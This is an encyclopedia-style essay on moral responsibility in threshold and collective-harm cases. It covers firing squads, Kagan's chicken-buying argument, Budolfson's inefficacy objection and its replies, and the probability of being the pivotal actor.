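# Moral responsibility when an actor cannot know whether its act triggers a harm

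## What it means to trigger a harm without knowing it

Some harms happen only when enough people act in a certain way. Others come from a single act that looks just like many others. Either way, a person can know that their act might trigger the harm, and even how likely that is, but may never find out whether it did. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have all asked what responsibility such a person bears.

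Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* describes a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets and the other nine hold blanks, and none of the marksmen knows which rifle he has. They shoot at a prisoner and he dies, but each marksman knows only that there is a one in ten chance that his shot killed the prisoner.

Some prisons deliberately keep executioners from knowing whether their own act caused the death. At the Tokyo Detention House, three officers press three buttons at the same moment, and only one button opens the trapdoor of the gallows. Nobody tells the officers which one, in order to spare them some of the distress, according to *The Pressure of Death Row*, an article on Japanese corrections officers. One officer quoted in the article still spoke of guilt that lasts for years. By contrast, when Utah shot a prisoner in 2010, only one of the five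 rifles held a blank, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2010), so each shooter had a four in five chance of having fired a live round.

Kagan (2011) describes a different sort of case in *Do I Make a Difference?*. A village lives off a small lake. As long as every fisher keeps to a fixed catch, the fish reproduce and the village can go on indefinitely. If several dozen people each take one extra fish, the stock collapses and the whole village suffers, even though one extra fish does not seem to matter. Nobody knows which fish triggered the collapse, so each villager can say that somebody else caught it, and will very probably be right.

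In the marksmen case, only one of the ten rifles can cause harm, and which one is fixed before anyone fires. In the village case, the extra fish are all alike, and the harm depends on how many people take one.

### Threshold, trigger and pivotal act

A *threshold* is the number of acts, or the level of some quantity, at which a harm occurs. In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden defines a case with a threshold as one where, for some number k, the outcome would be worse if at least k people acted than if fewer did. A case may have several thresholds. In Kagan's example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25, so there are thresholds at 25, 50, 75 and so on.

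Philosophers disagree about whether the lake has a threshold. The lake is an example of what Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, calls "the problem of collective impact," in which enough people choosing differently would prevent serious harm, yet no one person's choice seems to make a difference. Nefsky has argued that there may be no sharp boundary between a fish population that can replenish itself and one that cannot. Richard Yetter Chappell replies, in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), that the word "healthy" is vague but the fish will still have some definite number of offspring. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, judges that Nefsky found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument for thresholds but did not show that its conclusion is false. The puzzle about responsibility arises even where everyone agrees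 that a threshold exists.

When a harm occurs once a threshold is reached, a single act can bring it about in two senses. The *trigger* is the act that brings the total up to the threshold, even if a later act would otherwise have done so. A *pivotal act* is one without which the harm would not have occurred, given what everyone else does.

Suppose the lake can lose 29 extra fish but not 30, and sixty villagers take one each, in turn. The thirtieth fish collapses the stock, so taking it is the trigger. If the thirtieth villager had stayed at home and the others had fished as before, the thirty-first villager would have taken the thirtieth fish, and the stock would still have collapsed, with 59 fish taken instead of 60. The trigger was therefore not pivotal, and by the same reasoning neither was any other act.

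If exactly thirty villagers had gone fishing, each villager's act would have been pivotal, whether it came first or last. Had any one of them stayed home, the total would have been 29, which the lake can bear. When the acts are all alike, they are all pivotal if the total exactly meets the threshold, and otherwise none of them is.

Kagan arrives at the same point by correcting himself. He first writes as if only the 25th, 50th or 75th customer affected the butcher's order, and then calls this a first approximation. If 67 people buy a chicken, the 50th sale prompts the order for a second crate, but 66 sales would also have led to two crates, so even the 50th customer changed nothing. If 150 people buy one, every customer made a difference, because 149 sales would have led to five crates instead of six. Whether a customer makes a difference therefore depends on how many customers there are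 that day, not on the customer's place in the queue.

The last act before a harm may also not be the one that triggered it. Nefsky imagines a machine that registers only whole kilovolts while someone turns up the voltage a nanovolt at a time. When the voltage is near the next whole kilovolt, a stray disturbance may change the reading, and then the last nanovolt played no special role. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* replies that, given the disturbance, some minimum voltage was enough, and some earlier nanovolt reached it. That seems right, and a lake probably behaves similarly, since a hot summer lowers the number of fish it can lose. But if the voltage was already several nanovolts above the minimum when the disturbance came, removing any one nanovolt would still have left enough, so none of them was pivotal.

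This surplus is called *overdetermination*. More acts occur than the outcome requires, so no single act is necessary. The outcome need not be a harm. Chockler and Halpern describe a candidate who wins by eleven votes to none when six would have been enough. The victory did not depend on any one vote, though the eleven voters together plainly elected the winner. The Utah execution was probably overdetermined too, since no single shot was necessary if any one of the four live rounds would have killed the prisoner. A closely related concept is pre-emption, in which one act causes a harm that another act would otherwise have caused. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, illustrates it with Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist who knows that if he refuses a job in weapons research, another chemist will take it.

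For the ten marksmen, the distinction between trigger and pivotal act makes no practical difference. The man with the live bullets fired the fatal shot, and the other nine, firing blanks, would not have killed anyone without him. Kagan allows for such cases in a footnote, saying that when each person's chance of setting off the harm is independent of what others do, the size of the group is irrelevant and only the actual trigger makes a difference. For a fisher, however, a "decisive" act can mean either the trigger or a pivotal act, and a good deal of confusion about responsibility comes from switching between the two meanings.

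### What the actor does not know

An actor may not know where the threshold lies, what other people will do, or which act carries the dangerous element. Voters know the exact threshold, because the rules state it, but not how everyone else will vote. The marksmen know how many of them will fire and that one live rifle is enough; they don't know only who holds it. A villager deciding whether to take an extra fish knows neither how many fish the lake can spare nor how many the neighbours will take.

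Hedden explains that where thresholds are few and far apart, most acts fall nowhere near one, so a person who learned both the thresholds and everyone else's plans would most likely find that their own act makes no difference. The exception is a person who learns that the total is right at the edge of a threshold. Kagan imagines a shopper who is given proof that the butcher reorders at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day. The shopper then knows that a 67th purchase will not change the butcher's order. He also imagines a light at the counter that turns yellow after 24 sales to show that the next purchase will trigger an order. A customer who sees the yellow light knows that the next sale will be the trigger, but whether it will be pivotal depends on later sales.

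It also matters when, if ever, the actor learns whether the act triggers the harm. Information can change the decision if it arrives before the act. If it arrives afterwards, it may still change what the actor feels and what other people think the actor owes. Election officials publish the margin within days. A marksman may find out in the act of firing, since a live round kicks and an ordinary blank hardly does. In Tokyo, somebody could presumably trace the wiring, but the prison prefers that the officers not know. The Japan Times (2018) reported that the purpose of the three buttons is to make it unclear which officer is responsible.

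Nobody at the lake will ever know whether they triggered the collapse. The collapse proves that the total catch exceeded the threshold, but not where the threshold was, and nobody can repeat the season with one fish fewer. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), Chappell accepts that the critical number may be unknowable and may depend on "fragile and fluctuating circumstantial details", but insists that it exists.

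Chockler and Halpern contrast their marksmen with a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. The doctor causes a patient's death but perhaps does not deserve blame for it, unless the doctor ought to have known of the danger. A marksman or a villager knows what harm is possible and that they may be causing it, so their ignorance is not the kind that normally excuses people. Criminal law calls it recklessness when someone causes harm while recognising the risk, and distinguishes this from negligence, which is missing a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* sets out this distinction and reports a stricter view from the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, that people are blameworthy simply for eating meat while knowing that they do not know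 whether the animal had significant moral status.

### The sixty-actor case

A simpler example avoids the complications of firing squads and fisheries. Sixty people each perform one act of the same kind. A single harm occurs if the number of acts reaches a threshold, which is set at random before anyone acts and can be any whole number from 1 to 100, each equally likely. All sixty know this and know how many of them there are, but nobody ever sees the threshold. Exceeding it does not make the harm any greater, and afterwards people learn only whether the harm happened.

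Suppose sixty people act, one after another, and the harm occurs once a certain number have acted. If that number is 30, the thirtieth person triggers the harm, but no act is pivotal, because the harm would still have occurred if any one person had not acted. If it is 60, the sixtieth person triggers the harm and all sixty acts are pivotal. If it is 85, the sixty people have run the same risk, but no harm occurs. When deciding whether to act, none of them can tell which case they are in.

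The case is artificial in an important way, because real actors seldom have such precise odds. The villagers might disagree widely about how many fish their lake can lose. The example isolates ignorance of the threshold by removing any doubt about what the others will do.

### Four questions and three answers

"Was this person responsible?" can mean several things, and an answer to one of them does not settle the rest.

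One question about an act that may have triggered a harm is whether it was wrong. This is difficult for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, because most such acts do no harm. Kagan argues that the risk is enough to count against them. He says that consequentialism "condemns" such acts and holds that they should not be done, but he does not call them wrong or forbidden.

How much the actor is to blame is a separate question, as the example of the doctor suggests. Blame depends on what the person knew or should have known, and on most accounts also on what they intended and what else they could have done. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternatives out of their measures. They have no doubt that President Truman was, in their sense of the words, partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they think that judging whether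 his act was morally reprehensible requires looking at his other options.

A person may also be responsible for the outcome itself, such as the death or the empty lake, and not only for behaving badly. Some philosophers hold people responsible only for consequences they foresaw, while others include those they could reasonably have foreseen. Philosophers also disagree about how much a person must foresee. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Zimmerman requires only a belief that there is some probability of the harm, while most writers require the actor to foresee that their conduct makes the harm more likely. In the village, a fisher who is certain that the neighbours will strip the lake regardless meets Zimmerman's requirement but not the stricter one, because the fisher foresees the collapse but does not foresee that taking one more fish will make it more likely.

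Finally, *liability* is a duty to compensate for a harm or put it right, and it doesn't have to depend on blame. The villagers could all pay to restock the lake without agreeing that anyone was at fault.

Three answers have the most support on how much responsibility falls on someone who knows only the odds. On the first, whoever was in fact decisive is fully responsible, even if nobody can tell who that was. Suppose the execution was unjust. One marksman is then fully responsible for killing the prisoner, while the other nine took part in something terrible but killed nobody. In threshold cases, this answer depends on what "decisive" means. If sixty people act and the threshold is 30, the thirtieth person is fully responsible if "decisive" means bringing the total to the threshold, but nobody is responsible if it means that the harm would not have happened without that person's act.

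On the second answer, an actor's responsibility scales with the probability, given their evidence, that their act would be decisive. Chockler and Halpern score blame along these lines and give each of the ten marksmen a tenth. This method differs from dividing the harm equally among everyone who took part, though the two are easy to confuse. They give the same figure for the ten marksmen, but their figures can differ in cases with thresholds. Kagan rejects equal division, arguing that a person's share of the total does not show whether their own act changed anything.

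The third answer is that everyone who knowingly took the risk is fully responsible. All ten marksmen made the same choice with the same knowledge, and the presence of the other nine does not reduce any one marksman's responsibility. People who hold this view do not think of responsibility as a fixed amount that a group divides. But they must explain what happens to that responsibility when the threshold was 85 and the sixty caused no harm, which is one form of the problem that philosophers call moral luck.

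Questions about blame, responsibility and compensation can have different answers. Someone might think that all ten marksmen are equally to blame, that only one of them is responsible for the death, and that the officials who loaded the rifles should pay any compensation.

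## The chance of making the difference and the argument from expected harm

People who cannot tell whether their act will be pivotal can often still work out how likely it is. For an act to be pivotal, the number of other acts has to stop exactly one short of the threshold. Let T be the threshold and M the number of other people who act. If T is 30, the act is pivotal only when M is 29; if T is 31, M has to be 30. Multiplying the probability of each threshold by the probability of the matching number of other acts, and adding up the products, gives the pivot probability:

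P(pivotal) = Σ P(T = t) × P(M = t − 1), summed over every possible threshold t.

In the sixty-actor case, each actor knows that the other 59 will act, so every term is zero except the one for a threshold of 60, and each actor's pivot probability is 0.01. There is a 0.59 chance that the threshold is 59 or lower, in which case the others cause the harm anyway, and a 0.40 chance that it is between 61 and 100, in which case even sixty acts are too few to cause it.

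The actors do not need to know how many others will act. Whatever M turns out to be, exactly one of the hundred possible thresholds would make one more act pivotal, so the probability stays at 0.01. When people know the threshold and are unsure only about each other, the probability depends almost entirely on how far the threshold is from the number of acts they expect. Suppose the threshold is 30 and each of the other 59 people tosses a coin to decide whether to act. The chance that exactly 29 of them act, making one more act pivotal, is about 0.10. If the threshold is 50, exactly 49 of them must act, and the chance of that is about one in nine million.

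Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if T and M are independent, meaning that learning one would not change the actor's beliefs about the other. Suppose a warden knows how many fish a lake can lose and always stops the fishing ten fish short of that number. A villager who knows this can be sure that one extra fish will do no harm, even without knowing the limit or the size of the catch. In such a case the formula must use the joint probability that T = t and M = t − 1.

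The odds change again when people learn whether the harm happened. If it did, the threshold was between 1 and 60, with each number equally likely, so the chance that any given act was pivotal rises from 1/100 to 1/60. If no harm happened, the chance is zero. The figure of 1/60 comes from the number of thresholds that remain possible, not from dividing the harm equally among sixty people. If the sixty had known from the start that the threshold was at least 41, only the twenty thresholds from 41 to 60 would have remained possible after the harm, and each act would have had a 1/20 chance of having been pivotal.

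### One actor advancing step by step

An actor may also approach an unknown threshold alone, for example by gradually increasing the amount of water it takes from a reservoir or the capability of successive AI systems. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between levels 10 and 20. At the outset, the unit from 14 to 15 carries a risk of 1/10. If the actor reaches level 14 without causing harm, the threshold must lie in the remaining six units, so the next unit carries a risk of 1/6. The risk rises with each further unit that causes no harm, to 1/5, then 1/4, and if the actor reaches level 19 without causing harm, the next unit is certain to cause it.

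In general, if F(x) is the probability that the threshold is at or below level x, the risk of moving from a safe level a to a higher level b is

[F(b) − F(a)] / [1 − F(a)].

For very small steps the risk per unit is the *hazard rate*, f/(1 − F), where f is the probability density of the threshold.

Each safe step in this example makes the next one more dangerous. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, calls this kind of learning "affirmative". A step reveals whether the new level is safe, but not how far away the threshold still is. His example is a reservoir shared by several users, which saltwater will ruin if the water table falls too low. The users know that their present consumption is safe, because the saltwater has not come in, but they don't know how much more they could take. Whether the risk rises depends on what the actor initially believed about the threshold's location.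 If those beliefs follow an exponential distribution, for instance, the hazard rate stays constant.

Small steps are no safer than a large one here. Moving from 14 to 17 in one step carries a 3/6 risk of crossing the threshold. Moving one unit at a time carries the same risk, because the chance of getting through all three steps is 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 1/2. In Diekert's basic model, where the damage does not depend on how far past the threshold the users go, they have no reason to divide an increase into stages and can lower the risk only by stopping at a lower level.

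The same reasoning would apply to the sixty actors if the harm appeared as soon as the threshold was reached. Someone who had watched 59 people act without any harm would know that the threshold was somewhere from 60 to 100. The sixtieth act would then have a 1/41 chance of triggering the harm, instead of 1/100.

All this assumes that a crossing would be noticed at once. Liski and Salanié (2026) drop that assumption in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*. They compare the problem to skating on thin ice, where the first crack triggers the disaster but the ice gives way only later. In their model nobody observes the crack. The Greenland ice sheet may be like this, since the warming that commits it to rapid melting could come decades before anyone can tell. The absence of a disaster so far then doesn't show that the present level is safe, and an actor who updates as if it did will misjudge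 the risks.

Suppose the effects of a crossing take so long to appear that the actor at level 14 could not have seen any yet. The absence of harm is then no evidence about whether it has crossed the threshold. There is a 4/10 chance that it has already crossed, a 1/10 chance that the next unit will cross, and a 5/10 chance that the threshold lies further on. If an earlier crossing would instead have had an even chance of producing visible effects by now, the probability of seeing no harm so far is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Given that no harm has appeared, the chance that the actor has already crossed is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, and the chance that the next unit will cross is 0.1/0.8, or 1/8.

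Liski and Salanié call the chance that the actor has already crossed the threshold the *legacy* of the past. It equals 1 − (1 − F)/p, where F is the probability, on the original beliefs, that the threshold lies below the highest level reached so far, and p is the probability of having seen no harm up to now. A recent climb leaves a larger legacy than the same climb long ago, because there has been less time for its effects to appear. If the actor stops raising the level and no harm appears, the legacy shrinks. To calculate it, the actor needs a record of how the level rose and when. Guillouet and Martimort (2024), who also study an unknown tipping point, likewise point out in *Acting in the Darkness* that decision-makers can reconstruct how their beliefs should have changed only if they can observe past acts.

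A legacy can make the next step look less risky than it is. In the example, the risk that the next unit will cross the threshold falls from 1/6 to 1/8 or 1/10, but only because the actor may have crossed it already. The chance that the threshold lies below level 15 is 1/6 if crossings show at once, and 1/2 if none could have shown yet. The lower risk of the next step hardly excuses a single actor, who also took all the earlier steps. Calculating the risk of each step separately would leave out most of what the actor has done.

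Liski and Salanié show that a planner's best response to a large legacy depends on how much going back to a lower level would limit the damage. If retreat would help little, a larger legacy makes it optimal to advance further, because the disaster may be coming anyway and the planner may as well enjoy the gains until then. If retreat would help a good deal, a planner with a large legacy should pull back, then advance again later if no disaster comes.

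### Kagan's argument

A pivot probability is small in most real cases. Kagan uses the example of a butcher to argue that it still counts against an act, because the harm is correspondingly large.

1. The butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25, and farms raise another 25 chickens for each crate.
2. A shopper has no special information about how many chickens other people will buy that day. The day's total is therefore as likely to be an exact multiple of 25 as to leave any other remainder, which makes the chance of an exact multiple 1/25.
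3. If the total is an exact multiple, 25 chickens would have been spared had the shopper bought nothing. If it is not, the purchase makes no difference to any chicken.
4. A factory-farmed chicken suffers more than the shopper gains by eating it instead of a vegetarian meal.
5. When people cannot know the results of an act, they should go by its expected results.
6. So the shopper should not buy the chicken.

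The expected harm is 1/25 × 25 + 24/25 × 0 = 1 chicken. Kagan admits that the real supply chain has more stages, with a supplier who waits for enough orders from butchers and a farm that waits for enough orders from suppliers. He thinks this changes the numbers but not the result. If the crate held 100 chickens, the chance of making a difference would fall to 1/100 and the number of chickens affected would rise to 100. The shopper doesn't need to know the size of the crate, as long as the butcher wants to avoid both running out of chickens and letting them rot, and so orders about as many over time as he sells.

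An expected harm of one chicken is an average, since each purchase in the example harms either 25 chickens or none. Over 2,500 purchases on separate days, about 100 would each harm 25 chickens, for a total of about 2,500. Using this average to judge a single purchase requires assuming that a 1/25 chance of harming 25 chickens is as bad as the certainty of harming one. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) state this assumption explicitly when they set out the argument in *Counting Your Chickens*. The assumption is standard, but someone who thought that very small chances should count for nothing would reject it.

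Kagan also gives a general formula. Suppose that n people act, and that one of their acts, nobody knows which, triggers a harm of size H. Their acts together also do an amount of good g, so that each does g/n. The expected value of one act is

(1/n) × (g/n − H) + ((n − 1)/n) × (g/n) = (g − H)/n,

which is negative whenever the harm is greater than the good. Kagan himself writes the harm as B, with a plus sign, and then says that the total is negative because B is greater than g. That works only if B is a negative quantity in the formula and the comparison is between sizes. Writing the harm as −H avoids the confusion.

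The formula assumes that the harm will occur if all n people act. In the sixty-actor case, the harm has only a 0.60 chance of occurring if all sixty act, so the expected harm of each act is 0.60 × H/60, or 0.01H, which equals the pivot probability multiplied by the harm. On Kagan's view, then, a person should not act if the harm is more than a hundred times as great as the good their own act does. If the harm is less than that, the act is worth doing. So is the whole set of sixty, since together they do sixty times as much good and produce an expected harm of 0.60H. The verdict is the same for one act as for all sixty because the expected effect of one act equals the average effect of the sixty.

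Kagan is defending consequentialism, but people who reject it can use his argument too. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, say that it needs only two ideas: that people have moral reasons not to harm others and to benefit them, and that a possible harm or benefit should count for more the more likely it is. Somebody who believes in rights or special duties can accept both. They add that reasons to join a collective effort should be proportional to the expected benefit of joining, because otherwise we cannot explain why an evening spent getting out the vote in a close election is better than an evening spent arguing with hostile strangers online. However, the argument needs a threshold, so it does not cover the harms that Spiekermann (2014) concentrates on in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*,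 which build up gradually and have none.

### The T-shirt seller

The most influential objection concerns the second premise. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, imagines that Richard prints paper T-shirts in his basement. For many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month, and he prints 20,000 at the start of each month because they cost him almost nothing. A neighbour buys the leftovers and burns them in a stove. If Richard ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month, so the 18,001st sale would trigger 5,000 extra shirts. One might apply Kagan's reasoning about the butcher and say that a buyer has a 1/5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts, and so an expected effect of one shirt.

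That is clearly wrong for a buyer who knows how Richard runs his business. The buyer makes a difference only if exactly 18,000 other shirts are sold that month, and sales have never come near that figure. Budolfson says the expected effect is "essentially zero" but doesn't calculate it. He gives only the usual range of sales, so calculating the effect requires assuming a distribution. If monthly sales follow a bell curve with an average of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, about 95 per cent of months fall between 14,000 and 16,000, and 18,000 is six standard deviations above the average. The chance of exactly 18,000 sales would then be about one in 82 billion, and the expected effect of buying a shirt would be 0.00000006 of a shirt.

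The result depends heavily on what the buyer knows. If the standard deviation were 1,000 instead of 500, the expected effect would be more than 300,000 times as large, though sales would then fall outside the usual range in about a third of all months, which does not fit Richard's record. Uncertainty about the threshold matters even more. Suppose the buyer knows the pattern of sales but thinks the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 10,001 to 20,000. Almost every possible sales total now has a 1/10,000 chance of being one short of the threshold, so the pivot probability is 1/10,000 and the expected effect is half a shirt. A buyer who has also noticed that Richard never prints more after selling 16,000 can rule out thresholds of 16,000 or lower. If thresholds from 16,001 to 20,000 are equally likely, the purchase matters only in a month when sales are unusually high, and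 the expected effect falls to about 0.03 of a shirt.

| What the buyer believes | Pivot probability | Expected extra shirts |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 18,001; sales average 15,000, standard deviation 500 | 1 in 82 billion | 0.00000006 |
| Threshold 18,001; sales average 15,000, standard deviation 1,000 | 1 in 226,000 | 0.02 |
| Threshold anywhere from 16,001 to 20,000; standard deviation 500 | 1 in 176,000 | 0.03 |
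| Threshold anywhere from 10,001 to 20,000; standard deviation 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 |

The threshold and the sales might be the same in every row of the table except the second. Those rows would then differ only in the buyer's evidence and, as a result, in the expected harm.

Budolfson concludes that "some number of people out of n will act, and I don't know how many" does not logically imply "my act has a 1/n chance of making the difference". Adding a premise that people have no further evidence about the number would repair the argument, but he thinks this premise is generally false, because people usually know something about which numbers are likely.

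Budolfson concludes on empirical grounds that real markets are much like Richard's basement. Supply chains contain *buffers*, which absorb small changes in demand before they reach the farm. A supermarket sells out-of-date meat to a dog-food plant. A rancher facing a bad year feeds the cattle less instead of raising fewer, and one who leases grazing land from the government tends to keep as many animals as the permit allows. Budolfson thinks the reliability of the buffers matters, not their size. He compares the shopper to a voter who knows from the polls that one candidate has a comfortable lead, and who has almost no chance of casting the deciding vote.

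He suggests that, by the same reasoning, switching off the lights at home has practically no expected effect on how much electricity a power station generates, because the change disappears when the company adds up its customers' meters and ignores the last few digits. This example seems weaker than the T-shirts, because ignoring the last digits also creates thresholds. If the company rounds its total to the nearest thousand units, a customer who saves one unit has about a 1/1,000 chance of changing the rounded figure, and any change will be a thousand units. Rounding alone therefore does not make the expected effect smaller than the average. For that, something else must keep the total away from the points where the rounded figure changes.

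Budolfson also raises a worry that would remain even if he were wrong about the facts. Suppose factory farmers deliberately produced more animals and wasted more meat, so that no single purchase could affect how many they raised. The animals would be worse off, yet an act utilitarian, who judges each act by its effects on overall welfare, would no longer object to buying the meat.

### Where buffers leave the thresholds

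Hedden replies that buffers move thresholds, and generally push them further apart, but do not abolish them. Kagan had already allowed that thresholds might be rare, and that most purchases would then make no difference. If a buffer halves the chance of making a difference but doubles the difference made, the expected harm is unchanged. Budolfson denies that the size of the effect rises enough to compensate, because a rancher who gets slightly less for his cattle will generally raise just as many. Hedden answers that this may be true for a year or so, but that over a longer period lower profits discourage new ranchers, leave existing ones with less to invest, and lead a few to switch to something else, such as raising sheep for wool. One purchase has a small chance of tipping such a decision, and the effect would then be large.

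Hedden's main point is that ordinary shoppers lack the evidence that the buyer in Budolfson's example has. He agrees that this buyer, who knows the exact threshold and the history of sales, has a negligible expected effect. But a shopper who has read about dog food and rendering plants knows only that the supply chain has buffers, not where they put the thresholds, and so has no idea whether the chicken industry is close to one. Hedden doubts that even experts could say, given how complicated the world economy is. Budolfson has worked out the expected effect for the first row of the table and applied it to people who are in the last.

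Hedden raises a subtler version of the objection in a footnote. Shoppers might know neither the threshold nor the level of demand, yet have reason to believe that the two are far apart, because a sensible producer sets up the business that way. This would be like the warden who stops the fishing ten fish short. T and M would not be independent, and even a shopper who knew neither could have a tiny pivot probability. Hedden sees little reason to believe that the chicken industry works like this. Unlike Richard, who decides everything himself, the industry has many producers, none of whom controls worldwide production or cares much about exact worldwide demand.

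*Against Inefficacy Objections* (McMullen and Halteman 2018) presents Budolfson with a dilemma. A buffer may be a stock that has to run down before anyone orders more, such as a warehouse of eggs that a producer refills when it is nearly empty. The size of the delivery then equals the size of the threshold, and Kagan's argument applies as before. Or a buffer may be a roughly constant amount of waste that would cost too much to eliminate. In that case the waste is the same whether or not a shopper buys a chicken, and the shopper cannot tell from seeing it in the supermarket's bins how near the next threshold is.

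McMullen and Halteman also explain which farmers would respond to a fall in demand. Most absorb the loss and carry on, as Budolfson says, but in a competitive industry some are always close to quitting. Many American chicken growers are heavily in debt and work on short contracts, and when demand drops, one of them has to wait longer for the next delivery of chicks or does not get another contract. To estimate the size of the effect, McMullen and Halteman use an average grower, who raises 329,000 chickens a year, or about 900 a day. If the smallest adjustment a distributor can make is to delay one delivery by a day, a shopper has roughly a 1/900 chance of affecting 900 chickens. The calculation assumes that shoppers are equally likely to be at any distance from the threshold, which is part of what Budolfson disputes, so it illustrates the reply more than it supports it.

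They also argue that purchases carry over. An unsold chicken stays on the shelf and brings the next order a little closer to being smaller or later, whereas a vote that does not decide the election has no further effect. They conclude that it is misleading to focus on the purchase that crosses the threshold, because every purchase contributes to some future crossing. This does not entirely solve the problem. If the butcher keeps a running count for ten years, one purchase fewer delays every later order by one sale, but it reduces the number of crates only if the ten-year total is an exact multiple of 25, and the chance of that is still 1/25. Carrying over does make Budolfson's kind of knowledge much harder to have. A buyer may know that this month's sales will be nowhere near 18,001, but nobody knows what remainder ten years of sales will leave when divided by 25. Budolfson seems to have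 seen this, since he stipulates that Richard's unsold shirts fall apart at the end of each month.

Isaacs and colleagues concede more to Budolfson than the others do. They say plainly that Kagan's rule is not right in general, because the chance of affecting n chickens can be smaller or larger than 1/n. They replace it with a formula that works for any number of thresholds. Let S(m) be the number of chickens that farms can be expected to raise if people buy m. The expected effect of one more purchase is

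Σ P(M = m) × [S(m + 1) − S(m)], summed over every possible number m of other purchases.

With a single threshold, S is flat except for one jump, and the formula gives the pivot probability times the size of the jump.

Their case then rests on what happens when people buy many more chickens. One empirical estimate they cite implies that an extra million purchases lead farmers to raise about 760,000 more chickens. (The increase is smaller than a million because extra demand raises the price and some other customers buy less.) Taken one after another, the purchases add an average of 0.76 chickens each, so if one has practically no expected effect, others must have an effect above 0.76. Isaacs and colleagues see no reason why an ordinary shopper's purchase should be one of the ineffective ones. A million extra chickens bought across the United States in a week would be fewer than three per supermarket,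 and an average supermarket sells over a thousand chickens' worth of meat in that time. It would be odd if three more sales made the next one far more effective.

They also give an argument that works even if S has many flat stretches and sudden jumps. A shopper who thinks that Americans will buy somewhere between 9 and 10 billion chickens this year, with every number equally likely, should average the effect of one more purchase over that range. Wherever the jumps are, the steps in between cancel out, leaving the difference between production at 10 billion and production at 9 billion, divided by a billion. Using a more realistic bell curve with a mean of 9.6 billion and a standard deviation of 10 million, they calculate that one purchase raises expected production by at least 0.68 of a chicken. They caution against taking this figure literally, but it is far from zero.

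Their calculation also explains why Richard's buyer can dismiss the chance of making a difference. The buyer's uncertainty about sales extends about a thousand shirts either side of the average, while the threshold is 3,000 away. A shopper's uncertainty about national demand, however, spans tens of millions of chickens, and production demonstrably responds to changes of a million. People can dismiss their chance of making a difference if their uncertainty about the total is much smaller than the distance between thresholds, but generally not otherwise.

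On the chicken market, the replies seem stronger than Budolfson's argument. There is good evidence that farms respond to large changes in demand. Given that evidence, Budolfson needs some reason to think that a typical shopper is further from a threshold than other shoppers are, and losses along the supply chain do not provide one. Isaacs and colleagues imagine retailers who send their orders by carrier pigeon, so that only one message in ten arrives. This would reduce the expected effect of a single purchase by nine tenths, but it would reduce the effect of a million purchases in the same proportion, and economists would have noticed. Constant waste does not help Budolfson either, because a shop that always orders a thousand chickens more than it expects to sell still changes its order in response to sales, just as a thrifty shop does. The wicked farmers in Budolfson's story would therefore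 have to ignore demand, not just waste meat.

The argument also does not need the expected effect to be exactly one. Hedden points out that if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, an expected effect of 0.01 is enough to make the purchase wrong. This margin is useful to people who worry about factory farming, but it depends on the example. If an act's benefit to the actor is nearly as large as its expected harm to others, a twofold error in the pivot probability could change the verdict.

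Budolfson's logical point still holds, and Hedden grants it. We cannot prove by reasoning alone that an act's expected harm equals the average harm, because the probabilities depend on the actor's evidence. If a demon misled everyone into thinking they were nowhere near a threshold, expected harm would give none of them a reason to hold back. Kagan accepts a milder version of this point. He says that if a shopper has proof that one more purchase will change nothing, consequentialists have no objection to it unless it encourages other people to eat chicken.

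### A threshold that no single act can cross

There are also threshold cases in which the expected harm of every act is zero, whatever the actors know. Hedden imagines infinitely many people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with a switch. Everyone spends eternity in heaven if only finitely many of them flip their switches, and in hell if infinitely many do. This meets the definition of a threshold case because the outcome is worse once the number of acts reaches a certain size, here the size of the set of whole numbers.

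No single act can make the difference, because one more flipped switch leaves a finite number finite and an infinite number infinite. Each person's chance of making the difference is therefore exactly zero, so even an infinitely bad outcome gives nobody a reason to leave the switch alone, at least on the usual calculation. There is no trigger either. If the people flip their switches in order, the total is finite after each flip, so no flip makes it infinite.

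With a finite number of people this could not happen. If nothing bad happens when nobody acts, and something bad happens when all sixty do, then at some point between zero and sixty, one more act must change the outcome. The infinite case has no such point. Hedden does not think consequentialists should be very troubled, because infinities produce strange results everywhere and few people have a firm opinion on whether flipping the switch is wrong. He concludes that the argument from expected harm cannot cover every threshold case, and that consequentialists should claim only that it covers most of the realistic ones. The example does show that a group can be certain to bring about a disaster even though each member is certain that their own act makes no difference.

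### What kind of condemnation it is

Even where the argument works, it is about what people should do before they know how things will turn out. The expected harm of each act in the sixty-actor case is 0.01H whether the threshold was in fact 30, 60 or 85. Someone who thinks the sixty are equally to blame in all three cases can appeal to this equal expected harm. But someone who thinks they are more to blame when the harm occurs can also accept Kagan's whole argument and add that blame depends on other things too.

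The argument also does not establish how the badness of an act relates to the guilt of the person who does it. Killing one chicken for certain and taking a 1/25 chance of harming 25 both have an expected harm of one chicken, so they are equally bad by that measure. It does not follow that a person who certainly killed a chicken and a person who very probably harmed none are responsible for the same thing.

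Kagan observes in a footnote that most of the acts his argument condemns will in fact have good results overall. On a day when 67 people buy a chicken, no single purchase causes any chicken to suffer, and each customer enjoys a meal. Each has therefore made the world slightly better by doing something that, on his view, they should not have done. Kagan calls it an important question what exactly this condemnation amounts to and what justifies it, but says that he will not try to answer it.

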